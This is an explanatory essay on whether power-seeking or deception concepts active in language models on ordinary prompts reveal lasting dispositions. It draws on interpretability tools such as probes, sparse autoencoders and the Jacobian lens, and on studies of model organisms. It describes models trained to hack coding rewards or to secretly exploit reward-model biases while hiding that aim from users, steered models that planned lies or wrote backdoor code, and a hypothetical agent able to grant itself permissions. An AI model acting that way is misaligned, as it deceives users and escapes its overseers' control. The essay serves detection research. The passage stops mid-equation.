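# Whether power-seeking concepts activate inside language models on ordinary prompts, and what that would show

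## Concepts, activations and dispositions in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, and researchers have become fairly good at finding familiar concepts in them, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program, flattery or sadness. Some of these concepts bear on safety. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports finding representations of manipulation, coups, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength in Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was then selling to the public. The researchers also asked the model everyday questions, such as "How are you doing?", and excluded concepts that also became active on a question about the weather. The remaining concepts included an AI that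 becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity.

Nobody had asked the model about that concept. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that its activation does not imply that the model has malicious goals, and they were unsure how the model uses it. They left open what an observer learns about a model when a concept such as power, deception or survival becomes active on a benign prompt (an ordinary request that neither mentions the concept nor invites harm). The direct evidence is limited. Much of it comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and much of it concerns deception or reward (the score a model earns in training) rather than power.

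### How a concept appears in the numbers

Current language models are mostly transformers, which means stacks of layers of a particular design. For each token the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the update that takes the stream $h$ through layer $\ell$ in two steps:

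$$h^{(\ell+1/2)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell+1/2)})$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step then processes the information already at the current token. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token it might produce next.

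From here on, an activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token. A prompt of 5,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers yields 300,000 activations, so "the concept was active" is always shorthand for "active at these tokens, at this layer".

Most work in the field rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls a central conjecture. According to this hypothesis, the model encodes many concepts as directions in the space of activations, and an activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. A concept is active when the vector has a large component along its direction. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and they interfere slightly. Researchers call this crowding "superposition". It is one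 reason nobody can pick out a single number in the vector that represents power.

The simplest instrument is a probe, usually a linear classifier. A researcher collects texts that contain the concept and comparable texts that don't, runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer. One common recipe, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* sets out, takes the average activation of each set, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to length one. The result is a direction $w$. For a new activation $h$, the probe counts the concept as present when

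$$w \cdot h > t$$

where the dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $w$, and $t$ is a threshold that the researcher picks using labelled examples. To take made-up numbers in three dimensions: if $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2, 1, 5)$, the dot product is $1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$, and with a threshold of 1.5 the probe fires. The big third number in $h$ makes no difference, because $w$ has no component there.

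A probe picks up whatever separates the two sets of texts, so the choice of texts matters a lot. Comparing dictators' speeches with recipes will give a direction that tracks ambition, but also politics, formality and whether the text is about food. The number of examples matters too. Templeton and colleagues built several directions by simple subtraction, using the same few examples they had used to find their features, and could not interpret any of the directions from the texts that activated them most. They attributed this to having very few examples rather than to a general problem with probes.

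With a probe, the researcher has to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the big model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation $h$ into a code $f$ with one number for each of the SAE's features, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h}$ by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number in the code. Training penalises both the gap between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and the total size of the code, and the second penalty pushes nearly all of the numbers in the code to zero. A feature fires on a token when its number in that token's code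 is above zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features could fail to capture as much as 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

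People, or another language model, label each feature after this training by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, and the labels can sound more specific than those texts are. Among the examples for the "treacherous turns" feature are a website that starts running advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who might go back on a promise after a confession. The "biding time" feature fires on dialogue about an army that is still too weak to fight. Features also fire on text that their labels don't fit. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to the input of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that more errors activated more concepts that had been inactive on the clean text. Some researchers use a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely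 to say.

### Instrumental convergence and power-seeking

The worry about power in particular is older than language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection, protecting their goals from modification and acquiring resources. His argument starts from harmless goals. A robot that exists only to play chess needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both, according to Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Money is useful for almost any goal, including those that, like playing chess, have nothing to do with money.

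Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal offers little protection. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, if doing so had no drawback and it had nothing better to do. He added that an agent may not find acquiring resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to do so, or if its rivals have already taken everything.

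Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. On this account, an agent can seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because it works out that more resources would help it achieve its goal in its situation.

Neither author made much explicit use of the concept of power. As Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), survival, resources, information and cognitive improvement can all be classed as power, and many later writers put power at the centre. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or control beyond what the task needs. An agent asked to edit one file is not seeking power if it requests write access to that file, but it may be if it requests write access to every file in the company.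 Philosophers dispute how much the thesis predicts. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney defends "an element of truth" in the thesis but shows that one often cannot use it to rank an agent's options without knowing something about the agent's final goals.

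The thesis concerns what agents do and why, and does not require an agent to represent power as power. The chess robot might seek money while representing only money and chess, so a probe for power could miss this behaviour entirely. A model can also represent power without seeking it, as when it summarises a biography of Napoleon.

### Represented, used, disposed

Claiming that a concept is represented means claiming that, at a particular layer and on particular tokens, the activation vector has a large component along the concept's direction. A probe or an SAE can measure only this.

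A model uses a concept when the concept's representation affects the output. Researchers test this by removing the concept's direction from the activations (ablation) or adding more of it (steering) and observing what changes. For example, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates SAE features to test whether a model relies on the concepts that are active while it reasons in writing and while it answers.

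In at least one example from Scaling Monosemanticity (Templeton et al.), how strongly a feature activated was a poor guide to how much it affected the model's output. Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer is Sacramento, which the model could infer from Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, and their state, California. Features for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles and California were all active, and ablating them had the largest effects on the answer. Yet the Lakers feature ranked only 70th in activation strength across the prompt, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest effects on the output. When the question was instead about the team's biggest rival, ablating the California and Los Angeles features made little difference.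 The paper calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact ranks may not be typical.

Even when a model uses a concept, it does not have to push behaviour in the direction of the concept's label. For example, Templeton and colleagues offered innocent explanations for the rogue-AI feature, including that a model might use it when telling a user that its training made it harmless.

A standing disposition is a different kind of thing, because ascribing one means making a conditional claim, mostly about occasions that never arise. The textbook example is a fragile glass, which is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest definition: an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. The definition has known counterexamples, such as a fragile glass that would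 survive a blow because it is well packed (philosophers call its fragility "masked"), but its conditional form is right.

The definition needs more detail before it can be applied to a language model. "Fragile" does not specify which blows count or what counts as breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes everyday terms like this from ones that spell out both the trigger and the response. "Power-seeking" is also an everyday term. A usable version might be that the model extends its own permissions when a task gives it an unsupervised chance to do so but does not need the extra permissions. Models usually sample their outputs at random, with some outputs more probable than others, so "would" has to become a rate. A model is disposed to seek power in situations of kind C if it does so there at some appreciable rate, and one model can be more disposed to it than another.

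A researcher looking for a disposition inside a model could look for its causal basis, which *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes as the property that joins with the trigger to cause the response. When someone strikes a glass and it breaks, the blow is the trigger and something about the structure of the glass is the causal basis. Different fragile things can have different bases for their fragility. In a language model, the natural candidate for the basis is the weights, the numbers fixed in training, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. An activation changes with the text, so it cannot be the lasting tendency itself, but it can be a step in the process that leads from a situation to an action, and so a sign that the basis is there.

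Some philosophers hold that believing something is just a matter of how one would act if the relevant situations arose, a view that *Dispositions* (Mumford, 1998) gives as an illustration. If the same holds for goals, then "the model wants power" is a claim about what the model would do, and no single activation, however strong, could make it true.

### A full disk

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on the company's servers. An engineer tells the agent that the disk on one server is nearly full and asks it to free some space. The agent lists the largest folders and finds 40 gigabytes of old log files, a 20-gigabyte cache that the software can rebuild, and 300 gigabytes of backups belonging to another team. The agent's account doesn't have permission to delete the backups, but it could add itself to the group that does. As the model writes its next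 command, an SAE feature labelled "power-seeking" activates. The agent then deletes the logs, clears the cache, reports that it has freed 60 gigabytes, and suggests that the engineer speak to the other team about the backups.

The request was benign, and the agent did nothing wrong. The engineers monitoring it have only a positive activation at a few tokens in one layer and a label that someone derived from other texts.

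One explanation is that the model has a standing disposition, produced by training and stored in its weights, to gain control when a task offers the chance. Here the agent could have granted itself a permission, and on this account the feature fired because the disposition had begun to operate. It did not affect the output, perhaps because the gain was too small or because other tendencies outweighed it. If this is right, the activation is evidence about how the model would act in other situations, and the same model would take the permission at some appreciable rate if it had more to gain or less supervision.

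Another possible explanation is topical association. The prompt and the command output are full of words such as "permission", "owner", "group", "delete" and "resources". In the model's training text, those words appear in accounts of break-ins, office feuds over who controls what, and stories about machines that take over their networks. On this reading, the feature fires because the prompt and output resemble those texts, and it would fire in much the same way if the engineer had asked the model to translate the folder listing into French, with no power to act. The activation would then reflect the words and how they were used in the training text, so it would not be evidence of what the model would do in any situation.

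The remaining reading is situational assessment. The model has correctly represented that one of the available moves, joining the other group and deleting its backups, would be a grab for control that the task does not license. Here the concept applies to an option, but it could also apply to a person, for example if the engineer had been trying to push a rival team off the server. Templeton and colleagues recorded a simple case of a concept applying to someone in the text. When the model was given a line in which John says he wants to be alone, a sadness feature was active at the words "John feels", representing John's sadness. On this reading, the feature in the server case should depend more on the facts than on the vocabulary. If the backups had belonged to the engineer and she had already told the agent to remove them, the feature should be weaker or absent, even though nearly all the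 words would be the same. Whether the agent then makes the move is a separate question, and in this case it did not.

These explanations are compatible. A model with a tendency to take control would still have to recognise opportunities to do so, which would require much the same assessment of the situation that a scrupulous model makes before declining them.

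## The view that activation on ordinary prompts reveals a standing disposition

Suppose a company's chatbot has a hidden aim of selling one brand of printer. If it praised the brand only when customers asked which printer to buy, a narrow habit would explain the behaviour. But suppose it also mentions the brand in a wedding speech, because the groom runs an office, and in a Python tutorial, because the example program prints an invoice. No set of canned responses would cover both cases, so the model has to compare each new request with its aim, and some trace of the aim has to be present while it works on the request. This includes requests where it never mentions printers, because it has to check each request to find out whether there is an opening.

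The main argument for treating activation on ordinary prompts as a sign of a standing disposition is that a model that pursues an aim in every reply needs the aim to be available in every reply. The aim may be stored in the weights, but weights influence a reply only through the activations they produce. If earlier layers retrieve the aim and later layers act on it, the residual stream has to carry it between them, and researchers can look for it there.

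Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument about reasoning in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited to a paper by its own researchers. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model has to hold seven somewhere between the layers that add and the layers that multiply. The residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, so the seven should be there. If many parts of the network produce a concept and many others use it, Nanda expects them to share one direction for it, much as programmers agree on a common format for passing data between modules.

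Nanda also describes models retrieving information before it is clear whether the information will be needed. At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves both basketball and Chicago, although the rest of the sentence might mention neither. He doesn't extend the point to aims, but it extends easily. A model that retrieves what it has learned about Michael Jordan at his name may also retrieve what it has learned about the assistant, including any aims the assistant has, where the assistant's reply begins.

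The argument has a gap, because a model could have an aim without activating it on every prompt. A woman who wants a promotion still wants it while she boils an egg, even though she isn't thinking about it. A model might run a simple check, such as whether the request concerns shopping, and retrieve the aim only when the check succeeds. Nanda also cautions that if one circuit reads a concept only when one specific other circuit produces it, the two may not use the shared direction at all. It is therefore plausible that a widely applicable aim is active even on requests that offer no chance to pursue it, but only experiments can settle whether it is.

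### The Jacobian lens

Nanda was commenting on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Each of the lens's directions corresponds to a token in the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't need a concept chosen beforehand, as a probe does, or labels added afterwards, as an SAE does.

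The construction starts with a small nudge. Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and change it slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that token and, through attention, at later tokens too. For a small enough nudge, the effect is proportional to the nudge, and a table of rates of change called the Jacobian matrix describes it:

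$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector at token $t'$ changes with respect to one number in the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$.

The matrix comes out differently for every text and every pair of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues compute it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, which they sample from text resembling the model's pretraining data (the large body of text on which a model first learns to predict the next token). They then average the results:

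$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\overline{D}_p$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages, and $\overline{D}_p$ is the average of the Jacobian matrices within passage $p$, taken over every token $t$ that receives the nudge and every token $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The result is one matrix per layer, which the researchers compute once and reuse on every prompt.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final step:

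$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which the model already uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. Norm rescales the vector first, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In effect, the researchers replace all the layers above $\ell$ with one matrix and see which tokens score highest.

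The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a direction generally inclines the model to say with what the model is using that direction for in that text. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the spider direction makes the answer "8" more likely, even though the direction doesn't mean "8". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that strengthening the direction in 100 texts raises the score of "8" by 6 points in one text about legs and by nothing in the other 99, while it raises the score of "spider" by half a point in 60 of the 100. The averages are 0.06 for "8" and 0.3 for "spider", so the lens ranks "spider" higher. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in their part of the commentary, call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". They see it as separating what a model is poised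 to report from what only affects its output in one context.

The researchers average the Jacobian, but they multiply it by an activation from a single prompt. Averaging therefore helps to establish what a direction means in general, but it can't establish that the concept is generally active in the model. To show that, a researcher has to find the same word in the readouts of many prompts unrelated to it.

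Being disposed to say a word is also different from being disposed to do what it describes. A model inclined to say "fraud" might be about to commit fraud, refuse to commit it, or warn the user about it. Gurnee and colleagues do, however, have evidence that representations that matter for speech also matter for silent reasoning. On the spider prompt, the J-lens listed "spider" at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activation alone, the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps made the implied answer the model's top prediction 70% of the time. The researchers also changed a smaller model's behavior by training it only on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect.

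The J-space is the researchers' name for the set of representations that the lens picks out. A vector lies in the J-space if it is a positively weighted sum of a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of its variance. It is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly reflects the next token. The researchers concentrate on the layers in between, which they call the workspace. Nanda reports that he has replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so the J-space isn't unique to Claude.

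If the J-space holds the concepts that a model combines flexibly with whatever it is doing, a general-purpose hidden aim ought to show up there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can try out detection methods.

### Deception words on ordinary coding requests

MacDiarmid and colleagues had built a model that hacks its reward, which means it earns high scores on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in how the tasks are scored. They began with synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on invented documents presented as fact. These documents described specific ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, on the coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its products. The model learned to cheat on a large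 fraction of the tasks and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had directly trained. After a final round of safety training, it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved as a coding agent.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the same 40 ordinary coding prompts to four models. Three were copies of the model from each stage, and the fourth was a comparison model that had gone through neither the invented documents nor the reinforcement learning. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system and mentioned no tests. The other half included a test and asked for code that would pass it. The researchers then counted how often words from a fixed list appeared in the J-lens's top 10 across the workspace layers. The list included "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants.

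They took the count at the colon after "Assistant", before the reply began; at the word "I", which they had inserted to start the reply; and as an average over the first 20 tokens the model itself generated.

One of the prompts asked for a program to check credit card numbers with the Luhn algorithm, a standard formula for catching mistyped digits. At the inserted "I", the comparison model's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts of the other three copies were full of "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately". There was no test to cheat on, and nothing in the request suggested deceit. The pattern held across the 40 prompts and for both kinds of request:

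| Copy of the model | Training it had received | Deception words at the inserted "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ordinary supervised training | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Invented documents about cheating | Already substantial |
| After coding practice | The documents, then reinforcement learning on coding | Highest |
| After safety training | All of the above, then safety training from human feedback | Lower, but still present |

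These results fit the disposition view quite well. The words appeared on requests that gave the model no opportunity to cheat, so they cannot have been a response to one. The count rose when training made the model cheat and fell when training partly corrected it. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, goes further and describes the model's malicious goal as visible even when the model wasn't directly acting on it.

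The signal was strongest at the inserted "I" and weaker over the tokens that the model wrote itself, which Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret as a sign that the disposition is tied to the model's identity. Beginning a reply with "I" may also bring up words about honest and dishonest conduct simply because it commits the model to describing its own conduct. But this can't fully explain the signal, because the comparison model showed essentially none of these words when its reply was opened the same way. Anyone monitoring a deployed model would be reading the replies it writes itself, where the signal was weaker.

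The words also appeared in a copy of the model that had been trained on the invented documents but had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat. This is harder to reconcile with the disposition view. A defender can say that the documents created a tendency to cheat and the reinforcement learning strengthened it. But training on many documents about cheating might also be enough to activate the concept without creating any tendency to cheat.

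Second, the lens found no signal in any copy on prompts that weren't about coding. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with a flaw specific to coding. That explanation fits the copy that had been through safety training, which behaved well in chat. It fits less well with the copy taken just before that training, which they describe as broadly misaligned. If that copy was also disposed to misbehave outside coding, the lens failed to detect it there. Either way, the signal was standing only in a limited sense, since it appeared across quite different kinds of coding requests but not on other prompts.

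Nanda was not particularly impressed by this experiment, for a different reason. He suspects that the broad misalignment that can follow from narrow bad training is easy to detect because models represent it along one very prominent direction. If so, the J-lens passed an easy test, and the result gives little idea of how well it would detect a subtler flaw.

### "Reward" and "bias" on an arithmetic question

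The other model organism had a more specific hidden aim. Companies often train models against a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of a human rater. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that these reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and replies that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to cater to these biases and to conceal this aim from users. They wanted to find out whether teams of auditors could discover the aim, some by talking to the model and others by examining its internals as well.

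Gurnee and colleagues compared this model with one trained without the hidden aim, using three kinds of prompt. Some, such as "Give me a recipe for banana bread", touched on one of the biases. Some asked the model about itself. The rest, such as "What is 17 times 23?", had nothing to do with the biases. The researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the J-lens's top 25 words in the workspace layers at the start of each reply.

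In the model with the hidden aim, the two words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often where a bias was relevant and somewhat less often elsewhere. In the comparison model, neither word appeared on any prompt. Most of the other words near the top of the list, such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", were ones you might expect when an AI assistant is about to speak. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model seems to have a standing representation of its hidden aim alongside its representation of itself, whatever the context.

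The arithmetic question is the best single piece of evidence for the disposition view. Its answer, 391, gives the model no opportunity to add chocolate. If the model had only learned a set of habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, or if it retrieved its aim only after checking that a request gave it an opening, neither word should have been active during a multiplication. Both were, so the aim is apparently active even when the model has no chance to pursue it, at least in this one model. This is also roughly what one would expect from extending Nanda's point about Michael Jordan, since the words appeared where the assistant begins to speak, alongside other words about what the assistant is.

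Gurnee and colleagues also tried the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, as though all layers used the same directions for the same words. With it, they found neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model with the hidden aim, so a researcher who had only the logit lens might have concluded that those concepts were not active.

The comparison cannot separate an aim from a belief. Marks and colleagues gave their model a belief that reward models are biased and an aim of exploiting those biases. The comparison model lacked the aim, and its description mentions no training on the belief alone. "Bias" naturally describes the belief, and "reward" could relate to either the belief or the aim. A better control would be a model trained on the same claims about reward models and then trained to ignore them when writing replies. If "reward" and "bias"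 also appeared on the arithmetic question in that model, they would reflect its knowledge or the text it was recently trained on, and most of the evidence for a standing aim would disappear. If they didn't appear, the disposition view would be much stronger.

The researchers also knew what they were looking for. "Reward" and "bias" were two entries in a list of 25, and there was a list for each of many layers. An auditor who didn't know of the hidden aim would have had to notice them among the entries about chatbots and assistants. Nanda is still very impressed by the result, because finding the aim by other means had been hard and had taken many researchers a while. He values the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses that an investigator might not otherwise consider. An auditor who saw "reward" and "bias" on an arithmetic question would at least know what to investigate next.

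But he doubts that the result carries over fully to real models. He points out that training a model organism tends to disturb its internals, for example by keeping concepts from its narrow training subject active all the time. Under that explanation, the appearance of "reward" on an arithmetic question would be a trace of narrow fine-tuning. He also expects the J-lens to produce many false positives in practice and would like to see data on how many.

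### Preferences that nobody planted

Gurnee and colleagues ran one experiment on lasting preferences in a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that didn't rely on a planted flaw. They asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. Where it had a clear preference, they asked again but began its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after those words, "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the J-lens readout. It was much weaker when the reply began with the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that plainly didn't fit the person it was attributed to. It was also much weaker in the pretrained version of the model, before it was trained to be an assistant.

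The model's output gave almost no sign of any objection. In 88% of cases it argued for the option that the researchers had forced on it, compared with only 3% when the forced answer was a factual error or an ill-fitting choice. So a preference that the researchers had measured separately, using the model's earlier choices, left a trace in the activations that the reply did not reveal.

This is useful evidence for the disposition view because it avoids the common complaint that model organisms have artificially vivid flaws. But it supports a weaker claim, since "BUT" appeared when something went against the preference. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Sonnet 4.5's views on food prices are active while it multiplies 17 by 23. A disposition that appears only when something engages it is still a disposition, and most human preferences are probably like this, but an observer who samples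 ordinary prompts will usually miss it.

### Where the argument is weakest for power

Neither model organism sought power. One cheated on coding tasks, and the other tailored its answers to what a scoring system rewarded. The words that Gurnee and colleagues searched for concerned deception, reward and bias. Researchers had also produced both flaws at least partly by training directly for them, whereas the worry about power-seeking is that it might develop without anyone intending it. A tendency that developed that way might not appear in a model's activations in the same way as one learned from documents describing it.

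A further, more theoretical difficulty is that the argument that an aim must be available in every reply may not apply to power. Both planted aims applied very widely, because a model can nearly always try to score well. Under instrumental convergence, however, power is a means to some other goal, like Bostrom's tax return, which nobody needs to keep in mind all year in order to file in April. A model that seeks power in this way could work out afresh on each occasion that more access would help, and represent nothing about power the rest of the time. The argument would then apply to the model's final goal, whatever that is. It would apply to power only if training had made power a goal in its own right, or had rewarded gaining access on so many tasks that the model came to look for it everywhere.

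A limit of the J-lens complicates the second possibility. Gurnee and colleagues concede that well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space altogether. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages broken into lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. It broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have been tracking the character count. Yet the J-lens listed no numbers anywhere in the prompt, and when the researchers swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. When they asked the model outright how long the lines in one passage were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. The same swap then changed the answer to "65".

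The character count was thus controlling what the model wrote, though nothing about it appeared in the lens's readout. A habit of acquiring permissions might work the same way if training had reinforced it often enough. This is consistent with the idea that an aim has to be present somewhere in the activations, since the count was certainly present and a probe might have found it. But the J-lens could be worst at detecting the dispositions that training has entrenched most deeply, so a readout with no sign of such a disposition is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Gurnee and colleagues say explicitly that they would not rely on the lens alone to monitor a model.

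The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant, the template lens, that covers about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, but a phrase such as "unneeded access" would still appear in pieces. The single words closest to power-seeking are also highly ambiguous. "Power" can refer to electricity or exponents as well as politics, and "control" can refer to a keyboard key. "Control" is expected on a request to configure a server, whereas "fraud" on a request for a credit card checker is at least a little surprising.

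These problems affect how to interpret the agent with the full disk, whose "power-seeking" feature fired as it wrote a command. Based on the two model organisms, the engineers could check the same feature at the start of the agent's replies to requests that have nothing to do with permissions, such as a multiplication, and compare it with the same feature in a similar model they have no reason to suspect. If the feature fired throughout in the agent and never in the other model, the agent would look a lot like Marks and colleagues' model with its hidden aim. If it fired only once the agent encountered the other team's backups, the agent might seek power when it is useful, or it might have correctly noticed what joining that group would amount to, and the engineers could not tell these apart from the outside.

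## The view that activation reflects only topic or training data

A language model needs some concept of power to predict even newspaper text. Its training data includes many accounts of coups, boardroom fights and films in which a computer takes over, and it can predict them better if it recognises a grab for control. On this view, a power concept activates on an ordinary prompt because the prompt resembles some of that text, or because developers recently trained the model on documents about power. The activation would then reflect what the model has read and would not be evidence of what it would do.

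### Features that fire on talk about a thing

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used much of this argument to warn against overinterpreting their own findings. They expected varied training text to produce features for deception and power-seeking, because Claude 3 Sonnet's training data surely included many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They also distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. The same distinction applies to power-seeking, since a model can know what a coup is and be able to plot one for a novelist without ever acquiring permissions it doesn't need.

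The labels in the list of safety-relevant features fit this view quite well. Those under power-seeking include "Expressions of desire to seize power", "Villainous plots to take over the world" and "Political revolution". Claude wrote most of the labels, and many describe kinds of text, such as mentions, discussions or descriptions of something. One feature under power-seeking fires on mentions of harm and abuse, including credit card theft, which has little to do with power. The "treacherous turns" feature appears under deception as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", a label that an engineer would probably find less alarming.

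Many of the features fire both on instances of a thing and on discussions of it. The feature for unsafe code fires on code with a security flaw and on images of people getting past security measures. The one for self-improving AI fires on forum comments about whether AI could improve itself. An observer can't tell from such a feature whether the model is doing the thing, describing it or warning someone about it. Templeton and colleagues also took the example texts from public web data, with no conversations between a user and an assistant. So the label on a "power-seeking" feature is based on text that people wrote for other people, but the engineers in the server example would apply it to an agent clearing a disk.

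Templeton and colleagues found that features were less specific when they activated more weakly. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A weak "power-seeking" activation might therefore mean only that the text is about a related topic, such as file ownership.

Steering is harder to explain on this view, because a feature that only registered a topic might have no effect on the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature for secrecy at five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With the backdoor feature held high, it wrote code that opened a port to outsiders and named one of the variables "socket_backdoor". Raising a feature for scam emails could get it to write one, which it ordinarily refused to do.

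But pushing a model hard towards a theme may just make it write on that theme. The researchers say they typically had to set features to values outside the observed range to get interesting results. In one case they held a feature for hatred at twenty times its maximum, and Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They did not conclude that Claude would say racist things in normal operation. The steering experiments show that these features can shape the output and so do more than record the topic, but not that a feature firing at its ordinary strength on an ordinary prompt inclines the model to do anything.

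### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It derives the objective for training SAEs from a topic model, a much older kind of tool that treats each document as a blend of themes. In the best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, each theme is a list of words with probabilities. A hypothetical news story about a takeover bid might come out as 60% finance, 30% law and 10% war. The 10% would come from words like "hostile", "raid" and "defence", even though the story describes no fighting.

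Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors. They imagine that an embedding (the vector a network computes for a whole text or image) arises in the following way. Chance picks a blend of topics and a number of contributions. Each contribution belongs to one topic, points roughly in that topic's direction and has a random strength. The embedding is the sum of all the contributions plus some noise. They then run the process backwards and ask which topic weights most probably produced a given embedding $h$. Suppose there are very many small contributions, each topic's contributions nearly all point the same way, and the topics' strengths are independent. Under these assumptions, and with simple priors, the answer is the set of non-negative weights $f$ that minimises

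$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert h - Wf\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_k f_k$$

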